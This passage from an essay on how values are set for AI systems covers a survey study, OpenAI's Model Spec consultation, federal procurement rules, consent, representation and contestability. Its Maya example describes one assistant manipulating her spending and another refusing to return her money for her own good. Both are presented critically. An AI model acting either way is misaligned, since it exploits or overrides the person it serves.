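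A wider sample doesn't solve all of this. Participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study came from 75 countries, but they were English-speaking workers on an online platform, and their answers averaged 40 words. The researchers treat the answers as what was on people's minds at the time. Two people who classified a sample of the answers by value agreed only moderately. The researchers also take the fact that AI systems still make false statements as a sign that developers have failed to identify what users want. A simpler explanation is that developers know users want accuracy but can't yet fully provide it.

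OpenAI tried a different design in 2025, asking over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers. It then compared the rankings with the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. Most of the views agreed with the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and declined to change others, such as its restrictions on political messages tailored to particular audiences. Keeping those restrictions may have been wise, but it shows that the participants were advisers and OpenAI kept the final say.

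Governments can set values for AI through what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB issued guidance on these "Unbiased AI Principles" in December 2025. Unlike company rules, the principles come from an elected official. But people disagree about what is neutral, and the order took a side by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. The next president could also replace the order, as with Circular A-4.

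### Manipulation and paternalism

An AI can use what it learns from a person's behaviour or statements against that person. Suppose two assistants manage Maya's spare $100 a month. One learns from her purchases that she spends more when a holiday offer arrives on payday, and it times the offers to make her spend. This is manipulation, because it exploits a weakness to get around her judgment. The other learns from her statements that she wants to save. It moves the money into her pension and refuses to return it when she asks, which is paternalism, because it overrules her choice for her own good.

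Behavioural data are more easily used for manipulation and considered judgments for paternalism, but either can be used for both. An assistant could manipulate Maya by using her principles to make her feel guilty, or it could be paternalistic by deciding from her spending that she needs protection from herself.

Manipulation is probably harder to correct. Maya will notice when the assistant refuses to return her money, and she can complain or close the account, but she may never notice the timing of the holiday offers.

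Regulators also have to decide when to protect people from their own choices. Cordes doubts that experts are necessarily less biased than the people they want to protect. He recommends that agencies report the benefits of correcting people's mistakes separately from other benefits, so that anyone who rejects this reason for a regulation can see how much depends on it. An assistant could likewise tell Maya whenever it departs from her request for what it thinks is her own good. If she had asked it in January to refuse withdrawals in March, it would have a better reason to refuse, though she should still be able to cancel the arrangement.

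### Consent, representation and the power to object

People can consent to the use of their behavioural data only if they know what their choices will teach a system and where its developers will use the result. Someone who lets a music app learn from her listening has agreed to better playlists for herself, but not to help decide what millions of other people hear. If she knew her clicks would do that, she might choose differently, and her clicks would become partly a vote on what others should hear. People who take part in a survey or a public assembly at least know they are giving an opinion, but their consent doesn't cover everyone else who will use the system.

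Representation means deciding whom to count on some basis other than money or time spent online. A developer can adjust a click log so that a person who visits for six hours a day counts no more than one who visits on Sundays, but the log contains nothing about people who never visit. Researchers can seek those people out for a survey. Neither method can reach people who will be born in 2100, because they have left no records and can't answer questions. Someone alive now has to judge on their behalf, as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales has done since 2016, so the only source available for them is another person's considered judgment.

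To contest a value, people have to be able to find it, object to it and get an answer from someone who can change it. Written principles make values easier to find, because a critic can quote the sentence she disagrees with. A reward model has no sentences to quote, so its developer would have to show users what it had inferred about them, for instance that they prefer spending to saving, and let them correct it.

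Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee its critics a reply. OMB published a response to the comments it received on Circular A-4 in 2023, and Americans who dislike a discount rate can vote against the president who chose it. A chatbot company can ignore its critics. Its customers can switch to a competitor, but the landlord in the tenant's complaint can't.
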